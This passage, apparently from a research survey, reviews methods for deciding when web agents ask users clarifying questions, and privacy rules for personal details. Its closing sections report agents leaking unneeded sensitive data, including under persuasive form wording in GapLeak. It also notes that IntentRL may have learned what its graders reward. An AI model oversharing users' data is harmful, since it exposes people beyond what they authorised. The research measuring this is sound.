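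Another common approach is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty, which researchers call maximising information gain. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the flight is for work or a holiday, thinks both equally likely, and knows that the answer has no bearing on the seat. Asking about the purpose of the trip would remove one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.88 bits for asking about the seat, but it would be worth nothing because the answer wouldn't change the booking. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) makes the same point about measurements in general, which help only if they change which option looks best.

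The decoys in Ask2Decide test the same principle, but Tang and colleagues calculate the value of a fact from the worst case instead of from probabilities. By their method, the question about the seat would be worth the same whether the agent is 70% or 95% confident. This avoids estimating probabilities, but it ignores what the agent has learned from the user's history.

### Search again or ask?

Searching the user's history can raise an agent's confidence without interrupting the user, but the history may not contain the missing detail. Wang and colleagues calculate when an agent should stop searching. In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the history contains the detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the detail isn't there, so the chance of success falls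 to 21% for the second search, 14% for the third and 4% for the fifth.

When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the user. In this example, each search costs 0.1 and each period of delay costs 1. If sending a question costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits, up to five searches in total. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. If sending a question costs 3, the agent should search once before asking, and if sending one costs 8, it should search three times before asking.

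This is the decision facing the *Persona2Web* agent that searched for the user's baseball team and found nothing. However, the calculation assumes that the agent knows these probabilities and that a successful search always returns the right answer. A search can also return an outdated answer, as with the user who had switched from running to cycling.

### The rule on flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues use a language model for every step of the calculation. The model estimates how likely each possibility is and proposes several questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, then re-estimates the probabilities given that reply. The questions are multiple choice or yes-or-no, which keeps the number of possible replies small.

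Their flight task resembles a clarify-to-personalise query, because the agent has the user's history and can also ask the user questions. It sees which flights the user chose in five earlier rounds and has to pick the best of three new ones. For each of eight flight features, such as price and number of stops, the model estimates the probability that the user prefers a higher value, prefers a lower one or doesn't mind. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

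The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, before subtracting the cost of questions.

| Method | Flight score | Questions | Shopping score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.17 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Asks until 90% confident | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| Always asks four questions | 0.36 | 4 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Value of information, questions cost 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| Value of information, questions cost 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

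For flights, the rule matched the score of an agent that always asked four questions, but asked only 1.5 on average. For shopping, it did no better than the 90% threshold. After deducting 0.05 from the score for each question, the rule scored 0.52 on shopping, slightly below the 0.54 of an agent that never asked.

Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives for each task and the rule needed no tuning. But agents using the rule sometimes asked the wrong number of questions. In the flight task, when each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the agent set to that penalty scored 0.25 after deductions. The agent set to a penalty of 0.01 would have scored 0.28 with the same 0.05 deductions, so the agent with the correct setting asked too few questions.

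The opposite happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash played a mixture of the animal and medical games and each question cost 0.20. The rule scored −0.96 after costs, while never asking scored 0. If its estimates are accurate, an agent using the rule should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

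### REVOIR: asking, acting and being corrected

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues developed a version of the rule that also allows for corrections. They call it REVOIR and describe it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026). At each turn of a question-answering task, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists up to five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities.
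2. The model writes five possible questions and, for each one, imagines how a user with each of the five intentions would reply.
3. It estimates how good its final answer would be after each reply, and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
4. It makes the same estimate for answering immediately. If the user can correct a wrong answer, this estimate includes the benefit and cost of a correction.
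5. It asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise answers.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. They compared it with a version that used the same procedure but aimed to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the answer. The table shows results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven settings for how many words the user would tolerate.

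| | REVOIR | Reducing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The first answer is final** | | |
| Questions | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Correctness | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| **The user can correct the answer** | | |
| Questions | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Corrections | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Correctness | 0.57 | 0.56 |

REVOIR asked half as many questions when the user could correct it. The other version asked as many as before, because the possibility of a correction doesn't change how uncertain the agent is. The differences in correctness are small, partly because the possible range is narrow, from 0.49 when the model answered without asking to 0.62 when it saw the right answer and only had to reword it.

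In a second test, an agent prepared breakfasts in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. Each range covers two groups of users: those whose preferences had appeared in a method's training or examples, and those whose preferences had not.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
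| ReflectionDPO, a model trained to ask questions | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of users' preferences | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% is the better guide because it is for new users, while the 59% is for users whose own preferences were among the examples in the prompt. Without any examples, REVOIR roughly matched the agent that always asked, while asking only a small fraction as many questions.

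Keeping track of what the user might want mattered as much to this result as the rule for deciding when to ask. The figures above come from a version that separately estimated the probability of each preference, such as non-dairy milk. Another version used the same rule but compared whole sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than an ordinary agent that decided for itself when to ask.

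### Does more reasoning lead to more questions?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a model that reasons for longer may ask fewer questions about what it doesn't know. They ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort, as an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Two other small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to assess whether the user could help.

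For some factual questions, an agent can reasonably list several possible answers instead of asking. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini listed the actors from four versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise such lists, and with more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's direct answers beat every method that asked questions. But an agent can't list alternatives when it books a seat. The experiment therefore shows that extra reasoning doesn't reliably prompt these models to ask. It doesn't measure how much harm failing to ask would do on the web.

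### Can the user really correct the mistake?

In the seat example, the chance to correct a mistake reduces the value of the question from 1.8 to 0.15. This assumes the user notices the mistake. If they notice only half the time, a wrong seat is worth 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.75, and the question is worth 0.3 × (10 − 6.75), or about 1.

People sometimes miss mistakes in an agent's answers. To check their simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read conversations, imagine that they had asked the original question, and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the person was supposed to have meant. An agent that assumes users will notice and correct its mistakes will therefore ask too few questions.

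It must also be possible to undo the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- There is a full record of the earlier state.
- The user or agent can restore it without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An airline's "change seat" button might satisfy the first two conditions but not the third. If the agent gives up an aisle seat, another passenger may take it before the user notices. A user can delete a message after the agent sends it, but the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing an action can destroy later work. When they restored a saved copy of a file, they erased changes someone else had made since.

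A refund or cancellation may repair only some of the damage from an agent's mistake. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate apps. Before the user undoes anything, the interface shows which effects it can't reverse. An agent could make the same check before acting to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. It would then be more likely to ask before a non-refundable booking than before setting a search filter. The later the user answers, the more work the agent may have to redo.

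### How good are the agent's estimates?

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities, and language models often misjudge their own uncertainty. If an agent is 95% sure the user wants an aisle seat but is right only 70% of the time, it will value the question at 0.3 instead of 1.8. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes mattered most. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), larger models gave better probability estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently improve them.

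An independent test, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), shows what can go wrong. It adapted Dong and colleagues' method for customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Its agents estimated how much the best question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, and asked that question when the increase was large enough.

The researchers then limited three GPT models to one to three questions per task, with and without this check. The models asked about the same number of questions either way, but scored 4.5 points lower out of 100 with the check. Among the questions that passed the check, the estimated value did not correlate with an LLM judge's rating of the question's usefulness.

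As Zhang and colleagues say, this tests their adaptation rather than the original method. The adaptation accounts only for how certain the agent would become, not how bad a mistake would be, so it lacks the main advantage that the value of information has over a confidence threshold. The test also shows how easily a language model can produce numbers that look carefully calculated but don't help it choose.

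### Who sets the costs?

Researchers set the utilities and costs in these experiments by hand, and small changes to them can change whether the agent asks. If the wrong seat were worth 8 to the user instead of 4, the question would be worth 0.6 instead of 1.8, and an agent that put the cost of an interruption at 1 would no longer ask.

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. In its question-answering test, REVOIR bases the penalty on length, with no penalty for questions and replies up to a set number of words. Neither method seems to match what people find tiring. Zhang and colleagues had two people compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The conversation with more words in its questions was judged more tiring only 57% of the time, close to chance, while the one with less useful questions was judged more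 tiring 74% of the time. Users may therefore mind a short question with an obvious answer more than a longer one that only they can answer. This evidence is limited, because only two people took part, and they read 60 pairs of transcripts rather than having their own work interrupted.

Zhang and colleagues compare ways of asking without choosing a single value for the user's attention. They count a clear, useful question as one unit of attention, and a confusing or needless one as up to three. They then calculate how much task success a user would trade for one unit of attention if two agents suited them equally well. A limit of three questions suits users who would give up more than about two points of task success, out of 100, to save one unit of attention. Other users would do better with an agent that can ask freely. A web agent could offer this choice as a setting, as one participant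 who tried Morae suggested.

### Questions that help only together

Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both value each question as if it were the last one the agent would ask before acting. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that designers of expert systems long used this shortcut because working out the value of every possible sequence of questions is impractical.

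The shortcut undervalues questions whose answers are most useful in combination. Suppose a restaurant booking is worth 10 if both the party size and the time are right, and nothing otherwise. The agent's best guess has a 50% chance of being right about the party size and a 25% chance for the time.

| What the agent asks about | Chance of the right booking | Expected value | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
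| Nothing | 12.5% | 1.25 | – |
| Party size | 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Time | 50% | 5 | 3.75 |
| Both | 100% | 10 | 8.75 |

If each question costs 4, an agent that looks only one question ahead won't ask anything, because the better question gains only 3.75 on its own. But asking both questions would gain 8.75, more than their combined cost of 8.

An agent can avoid this problem by looking further ahead. *Depth or Description?* (2026) compares one-step scores with searches that look two or three questions ahead. These searches can measure the value of combinations of questions, but they have to evaluate many more possibilities. Another method needs less computation: it uses a simple score to choose each question, then calculates the value of continuing that way. For a booking form, the simplest solution is to treat the party size and time as one question, which also interrupts the user only once.

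### Details the agent never considers

An agent can calculate the value of a question only if it has thought of asking it. The *iPrefBench* agent that accepted pre-filled travel dates never considered asking about them. If REVOIR listed five possible intentions for that request and all five had the same dates, asking about the dates would appear to have no value, and silently accepting the default would look like a sound decision not to ask.

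Some of the experiments avoid this problem by telling the agent which things it might not know. Dong and colleagues supply lists of the animals and illnesses, and the features of each flight. Requests on real websites don't come with this information.

In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, requests left out an average of 7.1 requirements each, such as a price limit or package size. The agents learned only 31% of these, even with no limit on questions. Rating the agents' questions could not reveal this gap, because the ratings don't cover questions the agents never asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much of the missing information the agent obtains, as the ask recall metric does.

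A web page can show an agent some of the details it may need to ask about. Before submitting a form, the agent could check every field, including the pre-filled ones, and estimate how likely each value is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. This would cover the travel dates and the party size, but not a preference that has no field on the page, such as a user's wish to avoid a particular airline.

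## Can agents be made to ask better questions at better moments?

The simplest way to get an agent that rarely asks to ask more is to instruct it to look for gaps and ask about them before it starts the task. Ning and colleagues added a stage like this to *iPrefBench*, and the table compares the results with and without it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With the added stage | Qwen3.8-27B | With the added stage |
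|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Ask precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

The stage cured most of the silence, probably because it makes agents look for gaps before a pre-filled form can hide them.

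The instruction didn't make the agents good at choosing questions. It told them to ask only about details that the history couldn't settle, yet, judging from the scores, only about 67 of Sonnet 5's 178 extra requests obtained a new ask-only detail. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was about 54 of 94, so the weaker model chose its extra questions better.

Sonnet 5's needless questions didn't help it read the history better either, since its score on details it could infer from the history stayed at 74%. With the added stage, it got roughly three times as many of those details wrong as details it could learn only by asking.

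### Rewarding questions that reveal the user's goal

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to select questions. The model writes several possible questions, a formula scores each one, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a question by how much easier the user's goal is to predict after the answer. They presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assist the customer-service agents in τ-bench. After each of the agent's tool calls, such as a search of the order records, the small model either asks the customer a question or declines to. The researchers know the customer's true goal, so they can calculate the reward:

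$$R = \overline{\log P}(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation, question, answer}) - \overline{\log P}(\text{goal} \mid \text{conversation})$$

The bar means an average over the words of the goal. Suppose the typical probability the model gives to a word of the goal rises from 0.20 before the question to 0.30 after the answer. The reward is then log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the exchange only distracts the model and the probability falls to 0.18, the reward is −0.11. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero.

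Subtracting the earlier probability removes credit for anything the conversation already reveals. If the model could work out a user's usual restaurant from dining history in the conversation, a question about the restaurant would earn almost no credit.

The reward also depends on how the simulated customer behaves. If the customer volunteered everything, "Can you tell me more?" would score highly. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulator that reveals a detail only when the agent asks a specific, relevant question.

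They trained the model on 2,676 moments from shop conversations, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the main agent.

| Who asks the questions | Shop tasks | Airline tasks | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| The small model, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on an LLM judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
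| Trained without subtracting the earlier probability | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full request | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

Training raised success by about three percentage points over the untrained model and cut the number of questions by more than two-thirds. The main agent solved only 18% of tasks even with the full request, so better questions could raise success only a little.

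Deng and colleagues report that average success across five main agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points. But the five results in their table average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. This average also gives the airline tasks as a group the same weight as the shop tasks, though there are fewer than half as many airline tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent that gained most, the main benefit of training was fewer questions. The trained model raised the agent's success rate from 33.3% to 39.7%, about the same as a larger untrained model (39.6%), but it asked 0.7 questions per task compared with the larger model's 2.7.

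The small model asks only after a tool call, and in the paper's main example it asks because the call failed. A pre-filled booking form produces no error, so this training may not help much with silent defaults.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

Since an informative answer may not change what the agent should do, *CLEAT* (2026) trains on results instead. Starting from the same point in a task, the agent first asks about a chosen detail, such as the travel date, in one run and simply carries on in another. The difference between the two final scores, after subtracting any penalty for interaction, is the training signal. REVOIR estimates a similar difference without training, by simulating the user's replies.

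In the run that continues without asking, the agent can still ask questions later, so the comparison measures what it gains by asking now. If it would have asked about the travel date two steps later without harm, asking immediately earns no credit. *CLEAT* is therefore one of the few methods whose reward depends on when the agent asks.

### Ask the user or check the records?

The methods above train an agent to question the user, but many missing facts are in a database. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 events in τ-bench conversations and found that 89% concerned facts such as order details or company rules, while 11% concerned what the user wanted.

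In one example, a customer wants a later flight. An agent that only asks questions requests a ticket number it could have looked up. If the agent only checks records instead, it finds the available flights but books the wrong one because it never learns what the customer means by "later".

Their system, PROUR, imagines several versions of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. It then splits its uncertainty into two parts:

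$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between versions: ask}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt within each version: check}}$$

Here $p_k$ gives the probability of each possible next action under version $k$ of the goal, $\bar p$ is the average of $p_k$ over all $K$ versions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose an agent reaches the party-size field and considers that the user might want a table for two or for five. It knows which number to select in each case, but the numbers differ, so it should ask the user. If it knows the party size but not whether the restaurant has a free table, it would still be unsure however it interpreted the request, so it should check availability.

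PROUR asks the user when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, and otherwise checks the records if the remaining doubt exceeds a second threshold. Li and colleagues tuned these thresholds on separate tasks and trained only the model that writes the queries. They extended Deng and colleagues' reward to credit checks that make the correct next action easier to predict. PROUR averaged 28.2% success on the shop and airline tasks, 4.6 percentage points above the strongest earlier method, and took about two fewer steps.

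The split may not work for personal details in a stored history. If an agent hasn't searched the history, "my usual restaurant" could mean the Anchor under one version of the goal and Harborline Seafood under another. PROUR would treat this disagreement as a reason to ask the user, even though the answer is in the history. A web agent would need to check the user's history before applying this rule.

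### Training questions for long research tasks

An agent that spends half an hour writing a report has a strong reason to ask questions before it starts. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a report about deep research agents" but is a product manager interested only in closed-source products.

To obtain training data, they took 50 detailed research requests and removed the explicit constraints. They also searched the rubrics for grading the reports for requirements that depend on the user's preferences, such as a focus on market structure. They arranged the resulting questions in a graph, so that a follow-up appears only after the question it depends on. Different routes through the graph, with different answers, produced 2,347 exchanges.

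The reward is highest for a single question close in meaning to something the user wants:

$$R = \begin{cases} 2 \times \text{similarity} + \text{format} & \text{if there is no penalty} \\ -2 \times \text{penalty} + \text{format} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The format score is 1 for one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.7 therefore scores 2.4. The penalty for repeating a question starts at 2 and grows with each repetition, so the first repeat scores −3 and the next −7. The penalty for irrelevant questions also grows.

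Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages. They first trained it on the prepared exchanges, then trained a fresh copy on a mix of those exchanges and new conversations with a simulated user. They applied the penalties only in the second stage, because the prepared exchanges contain no bad questions.

In tests with nine questions per task, 36% of the final model's questions matched something the user wanted, and together the questions uncovered 27% of what the user wanted. Without the penalties, the figures fell to 13% and 16%. When an LLM judge's scores replaced the similarity measure, the figures were 4% and 5%. Deng and colleagues also got poor results from a judge's scores, which suggests that a judge can rate a question highly even if it doesn't obtain useful information.

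Reports from OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 out of 100 with no questions, 40.3 with the agent's built-in questions and 44.9 with *IntentRL*'s. However, the hidden details in both training and testing came partly from the same benchmark's grading rubrics, so the model may have learned what these graders reward.

*IntentRL* did less well against rival methods on two other benchmarks. On one, which covered different subjects, CollabLLM, an earlier method for training models to collaborate, scored slightly higher with both OpenAI's and Google's research agents. On the other, which used real people's profiles, OpenAI's agent scored 5.29 for personalisation without questions, 6.05 with CollabLLM and 6.10 with *IntentRL*.

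*IntentRL* uses a fixed number of questions, so the agent doesn't choose whether to ask or when to stop. Luo and colleagues set the number at nine because reports improved up to that point and got worse with twelve. Nine questions may be reasonable before a long report, but few people would answer that many to book a table.

### A web agent with both a profile and questions

*Orion* comes closest to the agent needed for clarify-to-personalise queries, because it has a record of the user and can also ask them questions. Hu, Ge and colleagues built it for shopping tasks based on the purchase and review histories of 1,000 real Amazon users, with about 30 records each. It calls a website's functions directly instead of clicking on pages.

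*Orion* first uses a language model to turn each user's history into a general profile and several smaller ones for particular interests. Someone who buys cheap household goods may still want an expensive camera, and a single average profile would hide this. For each request, *Orion* retrieves the most relevant small profile and combines it with a list of things the user generally avoids. It updates the combined profile after every step, including after the user answers a question.

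Hu and colleagues started the training with 400 example conversations between two language models, one playing the agent and the other the user. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a score from −1 to 1 for how well each action fitted the user's preferences. GPT-4o-mini scored the actions.

| Version | Correct results | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
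| Full *Orion* | 44.3% | 3.83 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 4.4 |
| Without the general and small profiles | 30.8% | 5.1 |
| Without profile updates | 31.6% | 4.8 |
| Without questions | 32.1% | 6.4 |

Removing the questions lowered accuracy by 12.2 points and added more than two steps per task, even though questions count as steps. Questions can evidently save work when the agent would otherwise rely on trial and error. But the simulated user in the example conversations knew both the profile and the right answer, and revealed key information when asked. Real shoppers often haven't chosen a product yet, so their answers would probably help less.

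Hu and colleagues didn't measure how many questions *Orion* asked or whether the profile already contained the answers. The results show that profiles and questions both help, but not that *Orion* learned when to rely on the profile and when to ask.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

An agent working on a task may overlook missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent edit code while a separate agent monitored its progress for signs that information was missing. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 code-repair tasks, after removing details from the instructions.

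With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the research, also reports 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with full instructions.

The pair was good at judging when not to ask. It asked nothing in 156 tasks and solved 120 of them, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 121 of the same tasks. The article's percentages imply that asking raised the number solved in the other 344 tasks from 153 to 227.

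Adding the separate agent also changed the timing: the pair asked its questions earlier than the single agent did, but later than an ordinary interactive agent working alone without the special attention to uncertainty. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 42% early, 43% in the middle and about 15% late. The ordinary agent asked 98% of its questions early.

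The pair may have succeeded more often because it asked about more of the gaps. Asking earlier may not be the reason, since even late answers helped in the code tasks that Gulati and colleagues used. When the model Kimi K2.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, it reached the same 69.4% but averaged 8.7 questions per task, compared with about three for Sonnet 4.5 in the tasks where it asked any.

*CONTRA* (2026) found that *Ask or Assume?*'s method often misses necessary questions, so its own method, also for coding agents, first generates a broad set of candidate questions and then filters out those that don't matter. With the same limit of five questions, *CONTRA*'s method had the best combined precision and recall for all four agents tested.

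Some evidence also suggests that agents shouldn't ask all their questions at once. In Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models solving logic problems were usually more likely to get enough information when they read each answer before asking the next question. Both approaches used the same number of questions, but the test didn't measure the burden of repeated interruptions. A web agent can still combine independent questions, but if the user's choice of flight depends on the travel date, it should ask for the date first.

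### Which skills do these methods train?

The table shows how each method handles noticing a gap, choosing between a look-up and a question, and timing.

| Method | Noticing the gap | Look up or ask | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues' added stage | Prompted | Prompted | Fixed before the task |
| Deng and colleagues' reward | Trained | Not covered | Chosen after each tool call, with no reward for asking early |
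| *CLEAT* | Trained | Not covered | Trained |
| Li and colleagues' PROUR | Thresholds | Thresholds, for company records rather than personal history | Thresholds at each step |
| Luo and colleagues' *IntentRL* | Trained | Not covered | Fixed before the task |
| Hu and colleagues' *Orion* | Trained indirectly, through task success | Trained indirectly, not measured | Trained indirectly |
| Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents | Separate agent, no training | Not covered | Left to the separate agent |

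Agents get the least direct training in deciding whether to consult the user's history or ask the user. *Orion* offers both sources, but its reward doesn't distinguish a necessary question from one the profile could have answered.

Pairs of tasks could train agents to choose between searching a user's history and asking the user. In one version, the history would contain the missing detail, and in the other it wouldn't. An agent would earn full reward only if it looked up the detail in the first case and asked in the second. The labels in *iPrefBench* show that researchers can construct such cases, though with 130 tasks and one user, it is too small for training. The pairs would also need to include details that a search can easily miss, so that agents learn that a failed search doesn't prove the history lacks the answer.

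### Does rewarding questions teach agents to ask too much?

Rewarding a model for useful questions doesn't necessarily make it ask more questions. Deng and colleagues' trained model asked fewer than the untrained one, partly because a distracting exchange can get a negative reward, while asking nothing gets zero. But their reward doesn't account for the user's time, so a question that makes the goal only slightly easier to predict still scores higher than asking nothing, even if nobody would want to answer it.

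*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses separate rewards for when and how to ask. Each question gets a reward based on how much its answer helps, and the whole conversation gets another that depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. A fixed model measures how much each answer helps, because the measurements could drift if the model being trained made them.

*IntentRL* penalises repeated and irrelevant questions, but it fixes the number of turns, so the agent can never choose not to ask. *Orion*'s reward doesn't penalise questions at all. *CLEAT* subtracts a penalty for interaction when the benchmark specifies one, so it can train an agent not to ask when an answer would help only a little. But this depends on the penalty being set well, and a simulated user doesn't get tired of answering.

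## What do privacy rules and developers' instructions require of an agent that needs personal details?

Methods that train agents to ask better questions may take the user's time into account, but not the user's privacy. Yet an agent that obtains a missing personal detail, whether by looking it up or by asking the user, then holds personal information and usually passes some of it to a website.

### Three flows of personal information

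Suppose a user tells a web agent to book a doctor's appointment near home next week. The agent may search the user's history and find that they always choose female doctors. The user let the browser save those visits, perhaps only to find the pages again, and may never have expected a language model to infer medical preferences from them. Whether the user has consented to the agent's use of the history depends on whether that earlier permission covers it.

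The agent may also ask the user for the reason for the visit. Consent is clearest when the user gives information directly to the agent, because the user can refuse. But users can decide sensibly only if they know where the answer will go, which might be the clinic's records, the agent's stored memory, or both.

Finally, the agent enters the details in the clinic's form. This flow, from the agent to a website, is the hardest to reverse, because the agent can't delete the clinic's copy. A user who tells an agent their date of birth hasn't agreed to send it to every website with a field for it. If the form has a space for an emergency contact, the agent may also send the phone number of a relative who hasn't agreed to share it.

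### Data minimisation and contextual integrity

The data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. It binds the clinic and the company that runs the agent, but not people managing their own affairs. The user's consent doesn't remove the duty, so a company with permission to process someone's history must still use only what the purpose requires. Article 5 also restricts organisations from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for.

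Which data counts as necessary depends on how broadly a company defines its purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that companies favour purposes such as "improving services", which can make almost any data seem necessary. Agents can be held to a narrower standard, because the user has authorised a particular task. Making a doctor's appointment, for example, clearly doesn't require last year's restaurant bookings. However, a request in ordinary language doesn't list the data it needs, and the agent may need access to a source before anyone knows exactly what it will use.

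Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, starts from people's expectations instead. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Judging a flow involves considering who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on.

The two ideas can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an agent learns the user's preferred gender of doctor from messages to a therapist. The agent takes only one fact, and the booking needs it, so the look-up might count as minimal. But the user wrote to the therapist in confidence and wouldn't expect a booking agent to read the messages. Conversely, a patient who gives a new specialist their whole medical record follows the norms of medicine, even if the specialist uses only part of it.

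### A look-up when needed, or a year of history in advance?

In *Persona2Web*, an agent that makes three look-ups, whether before or during the task, sees at most 60 of the about 2,000 entries (3%) in the user's invented history. Ning and colleagues instead gave their agents the user's entire log.

A company that did this with real users would have to explain why a doctor's appointment requires a record of their dinners and taxi rides. Accuracy would be a weak reason, at least for Qwen3.8-27B, which did as well with a small selection of relevant events. Reading everything also conflicts with contextual integrity, because it combines records from parts of life that the user may keep separate.

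Looking up personal details only when a step requires them has a clearer purpose, since the agent can identify the field it is trying to fill. But by then the agent has read the website's text, which can influence what it searches for. Looking them up before the task begins avoids this influence, so it could protect privacy better, provided that the agent loses access to the history once the task begins. Kim and colleagues didn't design their comparison to test this.

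### Do web agents disclose more than a task needs?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in simulated web tasks. The agents were supposed to use sensitive details only if the task required them, but they tended to use unnecessary ones by accident. A prompt designed to prevent this reduced the leakage. Running whole tasks also measured privacy more realistically than asking models about it, which suggests that a model can describe the right behaviour without following it.

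*SPILLage* (2026) classifies oversharing by whether an agent reveals information through its text or its actions. On a clinic's website, for example, an agent might type a user's diagnosis into the search box, or reveal it by opening only the pages about that disease. Removing irrelevant information before the task improved success by up to 17.9%, so protecting privacy can also help the agent do its work.

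*GapLeak* tests what agents do when a form requires a detail that the user hasn't supplied. The researchers built websites for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake. They gave each agent a summary of the information it needed, but left out one required detail. The agent could find that detail in more sensitive records that the user hadn't offered, such as account pages or medical files.

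The forms also had optional fields that the task didn't require. An ordinary version included them without comment, while a persuasive version suggested that extra details would be helpful. Neither contained hidden instructions. The researchers tested three agent programs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran each combination ten times.

With the persuasive form and a missing detail, the average disclosure score for completed tasks was about 37%. For the user's own information, the score averages the share of sensitive categories that the agent submitted and those categories' share of the total sensitivity. If an agent submits three of ten categories and those three account for 40% of the total sensitivity, it scores 35%. The 37% is therefore not the share of runs with a leak. A separate score covers other people's information, such as relatives' phone numbers.

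The success rates are easier to interpret. The last column below is the second divided by the first.

| Condition | Completed the task | Completed it with no extra disclosure | Share of completed tasks with no extra disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form, all records offered | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Persuasive form, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
| Persuasive form, one detail missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 25% |
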